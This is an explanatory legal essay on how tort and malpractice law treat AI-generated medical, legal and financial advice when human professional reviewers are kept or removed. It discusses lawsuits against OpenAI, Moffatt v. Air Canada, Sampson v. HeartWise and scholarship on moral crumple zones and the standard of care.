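# Liability law and the removal of human supervisors from AI advice in medicine, law and finance

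## The claim and the legal terms it depends on

AI systems now answer medical, legal and financial questions that people used to take to licensed professionals. A company can have a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser check each answer before anyone acts on it (supervised advice), or send answers straight to the person who asked (fully automated advice). The company has to pay professionals to check answers. Whether checking also increases what it pays in lawsuits depends mostly on tort law, the rules under which people who wrongfully harm others must compensate them. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. Some legal scholars think these rules encourage companies to remove the professional. Others think a company gains by keeping a professional to take the blame.

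### One wrong dose

Suppose a woman with epilepsy wants to come off her anti-seizure medicine. An AI system produces a schedule that cuts her dose to zero in a few days, when it should take weeks. She follows it, has a seizure and breaks her hip.

The schedule could have come from a clinic where a doctor checked it against her records, thought it looked fine and signed it. It could have come from a clinic where a doctor with a long queue of AI drafts clicked "approve" without opening hers. Or she could have asked a chatbot at home, with no clinic involved. The injury is the same in each case, but she would sue different people on different grounds.

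If the doctor read the schedule, the patient can sue the doctor, and the clinic as the doctor's employer. She has to show that a competent doctor would have caught the mistake, since a careful professional can be wrong without being negligent. She can also try suing the company that built the AI system, but its lawyers will answer that a doctor reviewed the software's output before it reached her.

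If the doctor approved the dose change without reading it, the defendants are the same, but the doctor's defense is weaker, because it is hard to argue that competent doctors do this. The clinic must now also explain the workload it set. The failure to read still doesn't settle the case, because it would not have caused the injury if the error had been so subtle that a careful doctor would also have approved the change. A taper of a few days isn't subtle, so the plaintiff probably wins.

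With the chatbot, she has no doctor or doctor's employer to sue. She can't sue the chatbot either. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, points out in Medical Economics' *When AI practices medicine, who gets sued?* that the law has no framework for suing a machine. The remaining possible defendant is the company behind the chatbot.

A similar case is already in court. On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that Wan died of a seizure after getting advice from ChatGPT on lowering the dose of her epilepsy drug. Her parents say she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy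 Drug* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule and so, in effect, practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has yet tested whether the taper contributed to her death. Wan had a doctor, and used ChatGPT to draft messages to that doctor about an antidepressant, but ChatGPT's answers came to her directly.

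Two suits against OpenAI list defective design, failure to warn and negligence among their grounds, but not malpractice. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also lists "negligent undertaking", which roughly means taking on a service for someone and then performing it carelessly. In the other suit, a family also pleaded wrongful death over a fatal overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

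### The parties and the law

The developer is the company that builds the AI system. The deployer offers the system's advice to patients, clients or customers. In the first two versions of the epilepsy story, the deployer is a clinic. In the last, it is the chatbot company, which is usually also the developer. The professional is the licensed person who reviews the advice, if anyone does. The user is the person who receives the advice and is harmed if it is wrong. Some users have much more say than others in whether AI is used. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a patient whose hospital applies AI to her case without her knowledge, and thinks liability rules have to work for both.

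Most claims against any of these parties are claims in negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the four things that the injured person must ordinarily prove:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed her some level of care. A motorist owes other people reasonable care. A doctor owes patients the care and prudence that prevail in the medical community, which is the profession's standard of care.
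- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that level.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough, which normally means that the defendant could have anticipated this kind of harm.
- **Damage.** She suffered an injury that courts recognise. Bodily injury and property damage qualify. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money with no injury or property damage behind it.

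The rule on economic loss matters a great deal to someone who loses her savings on a chatbot's investment advice, but little to the epilepsy patient.

The quality of the review matters when a court decides whether there was a breach. Courts often use the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Reading a dosing schedule takes a doctor minutes and the loss is a seizure, so a doctor who skips it is clearly negligent. Other cases are much harder. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, considers a hospital that uses AI to find tumours no doctor could see in the image. The doctor has no way to check the output by eye, so B approaches infinity, and a doctor who passes on an error may not have been negligent.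 A signature on the file therefore doesn't guarantee the patient a good claim. Meaningful oversight, where the reviewer has the time, skill, information and authority to change the result, is different from nominal oversight, where review exists on paper but rarely changes anything.

**Malpractice** is negligence by a professional. Courts measure it against the profession's standard of care, which expert witnesses usually have to explain.

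**Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For example, a clinic must pay when a doctor it employs negligently injures a patient.

**Product liability** lets a person injured by a defective product recover from its commercial seller without proving carelessness. She must still show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused her injury. Whether advice from software counts as a product is contested.

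**Immunity** blocks a claim even when the injured person could prove every element of it. The best-known example for internet services is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for content that others provide. In a draft article on health advice from language models, Gringras argues that Section 230 almost certainly does not cover text that an AI system generates itself.

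### The argument for removing the supervisor

The claim that liability law rewards deployers for dropping the professional needs five premises:

1. A supervising professional brings a duty and a defendant that would otherwise be absent.
2. The supervisor attracts extra blame when departing from the machine's advice.
3. Without a professional, the injured person has weaker claims.
4. The deployer keeps the saving.
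5. Deployers act on it.

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) gives an early and influential version of the claim. It starts from a future in which machines are demonstrably better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. Because malpractice law ties the standard of care to what competent providers do, hospitals that still relied on unaided doctors would face negligence claims whenever things went wrong. For a while, a doctor and a machine together might do better than either alone, since they make different mistakes. But as the machine improved, the doctor's corrections would more often make the diagnosis worse. A physician who overrode the machine would then take "a terrible malpractice risk", as would the employer. The risk of liability would therefore encourage both to leave diagnosis to the machine.

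This version depends mostly on the extra blame for overriding the machine, and hardly at all on patients having weaker claims. A hospital that paid in full for every machine error would still want to remove the doctor if the doctor only added errors. An argument from the missing defendant doesn't need to assume that the machine is better than the doctor, or even as good. If patients can rarely recover damages for a chatbot's mistakes, the chatbot can be cheaper for its owner while hurting more people. This possibility is more worrying, and it depends on the premise that patients have weaker claims.

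Scholars disagree on that premise. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, expects injured people to struggle because they may lack the information to show causation, a court may decide that software is not a product, and defects are hard to prove in a system nobody can inspect properly. Companies may also point to disclosures meant to shift liability to users, a defence that Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* anticipates and opposes. Herbosch is less worried, as he thinks AI largely resembles products that courts already handle and that tort law needs only some targeted repairs. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes liability as centring on the user for ordinary generative AI, but shifting to what the manufacturer could foresee once a system decides without human oversight. If courts follow that pattern, removing the professional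 shifts liability to the developer instead of reducing it. Frank Pasquale goes further in Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, arguing for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, when automation cuts out professional review and a preventable injury follows. He is proposing what courts should do, so his argument doesn't show that patients can recover damages today.

The saving from removing human reviewers has two parts, wages and liability, which may go to different parties. A deployer that stops paying reviewers keeps the money unless competition forces it to lower its prices. Who benefits from any reduction in liability depends on contracts. Tschider notes that developers who license AI to other organisations are likely to limit their own liability or require the buyer to cover their losses. A hospital that signs such a contract and removes its doctors from review may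 end up bearing the developer's risk.

The hardest part to establish is whether deployers act on any of this, because wages alone would lead them to replace human reviewers. Froomkin and his co-authors concede that, if the price is right, economics could produce a very similar result without malpractice law. So a clinic that replaces its reviewers with software is weak evidence for the legal argument. Better evidence would be deployers automating where liability is light and keeping their reviewers where it is heavy, with wages and error rates about the same in both places.

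### The reviewer as a shield

The rival view accepts that supervisors attract blame but draws the opposite conclusion. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, collect evidence that human reviewers are often ineffective because they approve decisions without checking them, defer too much to the machine, or lose skills they no longer use. People blame them anyway, as Boeing at first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left gaps in the pilots' training materials.

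Tschider argues that companies can exploit this habit deliberately, placing a person in the process as a "liability shield" who absorbs blame and reduces the company's regulatory obligations. The researcher Madeleine Elish named this position a "moral crumple zone". Tschider's main example is Tesla, whose manuals tell drivers to watch the road and stay ready to take over at all times. When drivers using Autopilot crashed, Tesla pointed to their conduct, and it won trials in April and October 2023. Htin gives a starker case from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018 after the system failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

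In medicine, many already accept that doctors are responsible for the decisions they make with AI. According to CAFE, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, issued guidance in April 2024 under which physicians stay fully responsible for AI-assisted decisions. Medical Economics (2025) reports on focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons generally agreed that final responsibility was theirs. Most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability unless there was a clear defect.

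If the rival view is right, a doctor who approves the AI's advice without reading it is cheaper for a company than either a careful doctor or a chatbot alone, because that doctor costs little per case and can be blamed afterwards. The rival view therefore predicts nominal oversight, while the other view predicts fully automated advice. Under either view, a company has little reason to pay for meaningful oversight.

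Another version of the shield requires no professional. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a near-fatal pulmonary embolism. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). A statement like that treats the patient as the reviewer, responsible for checking advice he asked for because he couldn't judge the matter himself.

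### Cheaper for whom

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify who "cheaper" applies to. The doctor who approved the schedule unread helps the developer, which can blame the doctor, but is a liability for the clinic, because an employer pays for its employees' negligence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed, while whoever designed the faulty layer underneath is not. Without the doctor, the clinic may save money while the developer loses its best defence.

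The RISE Act, a bill before the US Congress, would write this split into federal law. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its system's errors when a "learned professional" uses the system to serve a client. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the developer would in return have to publish and update technical documentation and known failure modes, and doctors and lawyers would stay liable for how they use AI. The bill went to a Senate committee in June 2025, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws in August 2026. Under this rule, a developer would want a professional on every case, since the immunity depends on one. A hospital would gain nothing from the immunity and would still pay for its doctors' mistakes, so it could easily prefer a system that needs no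 doctor.

A company that both builds a chatbot and offers it to the public can't shift liability from one role to the other. It compares the cost of hiring reviewers, including the lawsuits that come with having them, with what it would expect to pay without them. That expected payment depends on how often harm occurs, how often harm leads to payment and how much is paid.

Tschider points out that when no defendant is liable, the injured person bears the cost. A rule can therefore reduce what a company pays without preventing any seizures. On the standard economic analysis of accident law, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes from the economist Steven Shavell, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties could each reduce it, any party that faces no liability will tend to spend too little on safety. If the epilepsy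 patient in the chatbot case loses her suit, she bears the whole cost, and she is the person least able to tell that the schedule was wrong.

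## What a supervising professional adds to a deployer's liability

The argument for removing the supervisor rests on the assumption that a supervising professional adds a duty and a defendant that would otherwise be absent. Medicine is the best field for testing this assumption because courts have worked out the liability of doctors and hospitals in detail, and both already use AI.

### How a doctor's mistake becomes the hospital's

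Once a doctor takes on a patient's treatment, the doctor owes her a duty of care, and defendants in malpractice cases seldom dispute this. Someone suing a software company may first have to establish that the company owed them a duty of care.

Malpractice suits are usually disputes over whether the doctor met the profession's standard of care. That standard is the care a competent practitioner in the same specialty would give in similar circumstances, according to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society. Jurors don't know, for example, how quickly neurologists take patients off lamotrigine, so they depend on each side's experts.

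Traditionally, doctors weren't liable if they did what competent colleagues customarily do. About half the states have adopted a "reasonable physician" test, according to a study cited in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022). That test lets a jury ask what doctors should do, although experts still mostly answer by describing what doctors customarily do. Following custom doesn't always protect a doctor, however. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a patient in her early thirties for glaucoma, even though experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless. If an AI check becomes equally cheap, a court could apply the same reasoning to a doctor who skips it.

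When a doctor is an employee, the hospital is liable for the doctor's negligence even if it hired carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that employment depends on control over how the work is done, not only over the result. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors. Hospitals use this as a defense, though it often fails when the patient reasonably believed the doctor was hospital staff. A telehealth company that pays outside doctors to approve AI drafts could try the same defense. But the more it dictates how they work, for example by allowing them ninety seconds a case, the weaker that defense becomes. So quotas that reduce oversight to a formality may also make it easier for a patient to sue the company.

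A hospital can also be negligent itself. The classic American case is Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital, decided in Illinois in 1965. An 18-year-old football player broke his leg, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a cast that cut off the circulation. The nurses didn't check the leg often enough, nobody called in a specialist, and he lost the leg below the knee. The court upheld the verdict against the hospital for its own failures. Later courts applied the same idea to hospitals that let incompetent doctors practise on their premises. This liability for poor selection and supervision doesn't require an employed doctor, so a hospital can't escape it by automating.

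### Following or rejecting the machine

How much liability a supervising doctor adds depends on what the doctor does with the AI's advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, a short article in the medical journal JAMA, worked through the combinations:

| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor | Result for patient | Doctor liable? |
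|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | **Yes** |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Injury | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | No |
| Unusual care | No | Follows | Injury | **Yes** |
| Unusual care | No | Rejects | Good | No |

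The table follows from two rules. A doctor isn't liable if there is no injury, and isn't liable for giving standard care, even if it hurt the patient. The legal test doesn't involve the AI, because courts compare the doctor with other doctors. A doctor who ignores the AI and always gives standard care is never in a row marked "yes". The legally safest way to use AI is therefore to confirm what doctors already do, as Radiology Business' *How radiologists can avoid malpractice lawsuits when using AI* reports from the article. Using it that way would waste much of what AI could add.

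In the 2019 table, a doctor who overrides the machine in favor of standard care does not run the terrible malpractice risk that Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted for doctors who override a superior machine. Their prediction holds only once the standard of care has changed, so that competent doctors normally do what the machine recommends. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected the law to change slowly, with doctors able to defend unusual treatment by pointing to the AI well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting its advice.

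We can also use the table to compare supervised and fully automated advice. If there is no doctor and patients do what the AI tells them, only the "follows" rows remain, and every piece of wrong advice causes an injury. A doctor prevents some of those injuries but causes others by rejecting good advice. The hospital pays for injuries the doctor causes only when the care was non-standard. So a doctor who sticks to standard care might add very little liability, even if the patients would have done better with the AI alone.

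Scholars writing since 2019 see more legal risk for doctors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a transitional period in which a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool at all. By contrast, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that under UK law a doctor isn't negligent merely for declining to defer to a machine with better average results. In its view, the standard depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on. Jurors may be less lenient, since American experiments found them more likely to blame doctors who reject AI advice, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can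 Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

### A "normal" report in Alabama

The court decisions are less clear-cut than the table. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. The clinic belonged to two family doctors, who offered up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise. Clinic staff sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, whose software labelled each one normal or abnormal. Sampson's heart ultrasound was labelled "normal". One of the doctors reviewed the report, but by his own account nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images. Sampson's mother testified that a nurse practitioner in effect told her son he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

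His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court ended her negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons (Justia, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*). The licence left final decisions about patient care to the clinic, so the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and referring patients to specialists. She hadn't alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate thresholds. Her own cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program designed for people in their fifties. She had also conceded that Alabama's malpractice statute didn't apply to HeartWise, although all the negligence she described was in medical care.

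Her negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic survived. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, attribute this to the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output. But the court allowed the claims on procedural grounds, because these defendants had never properly challenged them in the lower court. It didn't decide how carefully a doctor must check software. It also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise, because there was evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company said about its tests.

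The doctors' involvement helped HeartWise, which could say that diagnosis was their job, but it exposed the clinic to liability. If HeartWise had sent its report straight to Sampson, it couldn't have used that defense, but his widow would still have had to find a fault in the program, and her experts didn't find one. They said the mistake was using this test on this patient. The JAMA table doesn't cover that mistake because it starts at the point where the doctor already has the AI's advice.

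### When software does the doctor's work

If a hospital removes the doctor and lets software set doses, it still owes the patient a duty of care, so she can still sue it. But she can't rely on ordinary vicarious liability, because software isn't an employee and can't be negligent in the legal sense. An AI agent "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it, so the law has to place the duty on someone else. The patient has to show that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, configuring or monitoring the software.

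Automation can reduce a hospital's liability much more than it reduces injuries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital's doctors make a gross dosing error, one that no competent doctor would make, in 1 of every 2,000 patients, and the hospital buys software that makes such errors in 1 of every 10,000. Over 100,000 patients, the doctors would injure 50 people, and the hospital would owe compensation to all of them, even if it had hired and trained its doctors perfectly. The software would injure 10. The hospital could defend itself against a negligence claim from each of those 10 by showing that it tested the product, monitored it and chose it because it was five times safer. That is a good defense, and the hospital might owe nothing. If the software were worse than the doctors, the defense would be weaker, but only if the patient could find out the error rates.

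Patients sue hospitals and clinics over how they handle software. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, in medicine and elsewhere. In one, plaintiffs alleged that an Atlanta hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. In another, a clinic and its staff were sued after someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. But plaintiffs struggled when they couldn't identify a specific design defect. They had to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it did, and that is especially hard with AI.

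Under English law, National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts owe patients a "non-delegable" duty, meaning that a trust remains responsible for careful treatment even when it hands the work to someone else. The duty also applies when trusts use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A patient doesn't have to show that the AI was an employee, but she still has to show that her care fell below the proper standard.

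Some American scholars have looked to the law of agency instead. An agent acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Principals are liable for wrongs that agents commit within their authority, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. This could appeal to patients because a court could judge the software's dosing schedule as it would a doctor's. If no competent doctor would have written it, the hospital would pay, however carefully it had chosen the software. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a legal fiction for tracing fault through AI systems, and compares the problem to that of corporations, which have no body or mind but which courts learned to hold responsible.

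One objection is that an agent has to agree to act for the principal, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes, and software can't agree to anything. This isn't a serious problem for *Governing AI Agents*, which expressly uses agency law as a model rather than applying it directly. Choosing the standard of care is more difficult. The law expects an agent to show the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances. If those agents are other AI systems, a mistake that every leading model makes might not count as negligent, and the patient would be no better off.

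Principals also escape liability for acts outside the agent's authority. A company could argue that it isn't responsible for its chatbot's dosing advice because it never configured the chatbot to give any. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns more broadly that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. This seems the best objection, since at least one company has already tried this argument.

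### An airline disowns its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site said that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

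The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on it. The airline had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

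The airline's case is a problem for the premise that a professional adds a defendant who would otherwise be absent. No employee had said anything wrong, yet the airline was as liable as if a call-centre worker had given the same answer. The tribunal didn't need to treat the chatbot as an agent, because it treated the chatbot's words as the company's own. A patient given a dangerous dosing schedule by a chatbot could use the same reasoning to stop the company from blaming the machine or saying she should have checked the answer elsewhere.

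She would have a harder time with the rest of her case. Air Canada had published its refund policy correctly on another page, so the tribunal could find carelessness without any evidence about how the chatbot worked. No company publishes the right dose reduction for each patient, so she would need evidence, probably from experts, of what reasonable care in building a medical chatbot involves. She would also have to prove that the schedule, and not just her epilepsy, caused the seizure, whereas the tribunal took Moffatt's word that he did not want to fly at full price. Air Canada lost its contractual defense because it never produced the contract, a mistake that a large AI company is unlikely to repeat. She would have one advantage over Moffatt, because courts compensate bodily injury more readily than the purely financial loss he suffered.

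The decision also carries little legal weight. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and its rulings don't bind American courts. Sookman (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools, and Hedley (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) thought it analyzed the problem rather superficially. American observers disagree about how their own courts are treating AI liability. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). For health care, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's outlook, finds that no clear framework has emerged for claims against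 AI developers.

### The protections that come with malpractice

A doctor brings some legal protections along with the duty. Many states have made malpractice claims harder to bring or less valuable than other injury claims. California caps what malpractice plaintiffs can recover for pain and suffering and generally gives them one year from discovering the injury to sue. Most other injured people have two years. These rules protect licensed health care providers. A company that answers medical questions with software alone may not qualify, so removing the doctor could expose it to larger awards and later lawsuits.

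Malpractice plaintiffs also usually need medical experts, who are expensive, to prove both breach and causation. In November 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court threw out a jury's verdict against a hospital because the plaintiff had no competent expert testimony that sepsis caused the death, according to ALFA International. Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the malpractice rules when the fault is in software. In the surgical microscope case, the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence because the software handled administrative functions, Mello and Guha report. Being outside the malpractice system can also help a defendant, as it helped HeartWise in Alabama.

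In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 1.8% of physicians said they had been sued in the past year, and 28.7% said they had ever been sued, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year*. The survey counts claims whether or not they led to payment (AMA, 2026), so the share of physicians who face a successful claim in a given year is even smaller. This low rate suggests that malpractice liability adds little to the cost of each case a doctor reviews, although it leaves out the cost of defending claims that fail. The estimate may not hold for a doctor who approves hundreds of AI drafts a day, because both the number of patients and the chance of missing something would be much higher.

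The protections may also be weakening. The Doctors Company's *Industry and Company News* credits reforms in the early 2000s with keeping claim frequency flat for two decades, but the insurer now sees it starting to rise.

### AI malpractice claims so far

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI-related malpractice claims in the United States for 2025 or 2026. The closest figure is in Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age*, which reports from internal insurer data that claims involving AI tools rose 14% between 2022 and 2024. It doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could have been from 50 claims to 57 or from 5,000 to 5,700. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that *Augmentation or erosion* cites. Malpractice claims often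 take years to resolve, so most injuries from the AI tools of 2025 and 2026 wouldn't show up in court decisions yet.

For now, people in the field expect doctors and hospitals to be held liable when an AI tool harms a patient. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that the health care provider is the liable party in most states. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who studies malpractice, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that software companies typically have little exposure to liability.

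Doctors are trying to change this. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws protecting physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals and others that require the use of a particular AI product to be responsible for its harmful errors. Under such a law, a hospital that made its doctors use a dosing tool could no longer expect them to be held liable for the tool's mistakes. The parties to a lawsuit would probably argue first about whether a doctor who approves the tool's drafts without reading them is using it "as intended".

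## The reviewer who disagrees with the machine

Doctors asking for protection from AI liability mostly worry that the tool will be wrong. Froomkin and colleagues worried more about doctors who overrule a tool that turns out to be right. If overruling attracts extra blame, a hospital that employs doctors to check AI output pays both their salaries and the added legal costs. The risk of extra blame depends partly on whether the law comes to treat the machine's answer as the standard a doctor has to meet, and partly on how jurors react to a doctor who ignored a correct warning.

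### Blame for a machine's failure

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system. A company may arrange this on purpose, or it may happen unintentionally.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.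 Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse. But the early coverage concentrated on them, even though the plant's managers had ignored a troublesome filter and its designers had left out the gauge.

A radiologist who has thirty seconds per scan and fails to catch an AI's mistake is in a similar position. One who dismisses a correct AI alert is in a different position, because she had control over the decision and made the wrong one. Fear of being blamed for the machine's errors makes a doctor check its advice more carefully, while fear of being blamed for an override makes her defer to it. Only blame for overrides supports the premise that a supervisor gets into extra trouble by departing from the machine's advice.

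### How a better machine could push out the doctor

Froomkin and colleagues begin their argument with old cases about new equipment. In 1932 a federal appeals court found the owners of the tugboat T.J. Hooper negligent for sending it to sea without a working radio, although no general custom required one. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. In medicine, failing to X-ray a suspected fracture went from defensible to obviously negligent within a few decades. Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to spread more easily than most medical technology, because a hospital can send its scans to software running elsewhere. They argue that once the software is demonstrably better than doctors, a hospital that doesn't use it falls below the standard of care.

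Following the AI then becomes the safe course. Doctors and hospitals that do so meet the professional standard, so they face less liability even though the standard has risen. The authors say that relying on a clearly ludicrous diagnosis would still be negligent, and that a doctor who believes the machine is wrong has a duty to step in. But if she steps in and is wrong, the patient's lawyer will tell the jury that the machine had the better record.

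Hospitals at first keep all their doctors and pay for the AI as well, so their costs rise. To save money, they have to employ fewer doctors and give each one more cases to review. The reviews become more cursory while the doctor's liability stays the same. The authors borrow Elish's term "moral crumple zone" and add that the doctor may be a financial one too. They think this can't last, because either doctors will rebel, malpractice premiums will reduce the savings, or the AI will become so reliable that insurers and hospitals force the doctors out.

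The authors mainly fear a later **diagnostic monoculture**, in which medicine and the law settle on one mechanised way of diagnosing a condition and young doctors stop training in the specialty. If someone then invented a sharper scanner, a trained expert could read its images with little trouble, but the software would need a large new set of expert-labelled images, and no experts would be left to label them. The problem gets worse if AI also chooses the treatment. If it always recommends a certain drug for a certain cancer, nobody collects data on whether radiation would have worked better. The authors say nobody could be confident that quality would hold up or keep improving, though they don't claim it must decline. They would therefore change malpractice law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

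Malpractice suits are a poor way to prevent a monoculture. It harms future patients who get a worse diagnosis than they might have had, and none of them could prove it. A hospital that dismisses its last radiologist therefore pays for almost none of this harm.

### Does a better machine change the standard of care?

In 2019, a machine that outperformed doctors was still mostly a prediction, but it is now much closer for some kinds of diagnosis. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were 21 generalists who scored 19.9% without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white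 jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

Those numbers could help a plaintiff's lawyer considerably, though they fall short of what Froomkin and colleagues assumed. Malpractice law compares doctors with others in their specialty, and the doctors tested were generalists working on cases that a hospital might well send to a specialist. The cases also came from written records, so nobody had to notice that a patient looked ill or was leaving something out.

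Amelie Berz, of Oxford's law faculty, doubts that even better numbers would be enough. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, she sets out what else English law should require before a doctor has a duty to use an AI tool or follow its advice. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did (the Bolam test, from 1957) and whether that opinion is logically defensible (Bolitho, from 1997). Berz would find a duty only under these conditions:

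- Regulators have approved the tool, and it suits the patient.
- A body such as NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the tool gave this answer.

She does not rely on average accuracy, because a tool that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor, and one that is better overall may still be worse for patients with rare conditions or for minorities who hardly appear in its training data. She also cites research in which hospital prediction models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries, although those models were trained on health records and have little in common with MAI-DxO.

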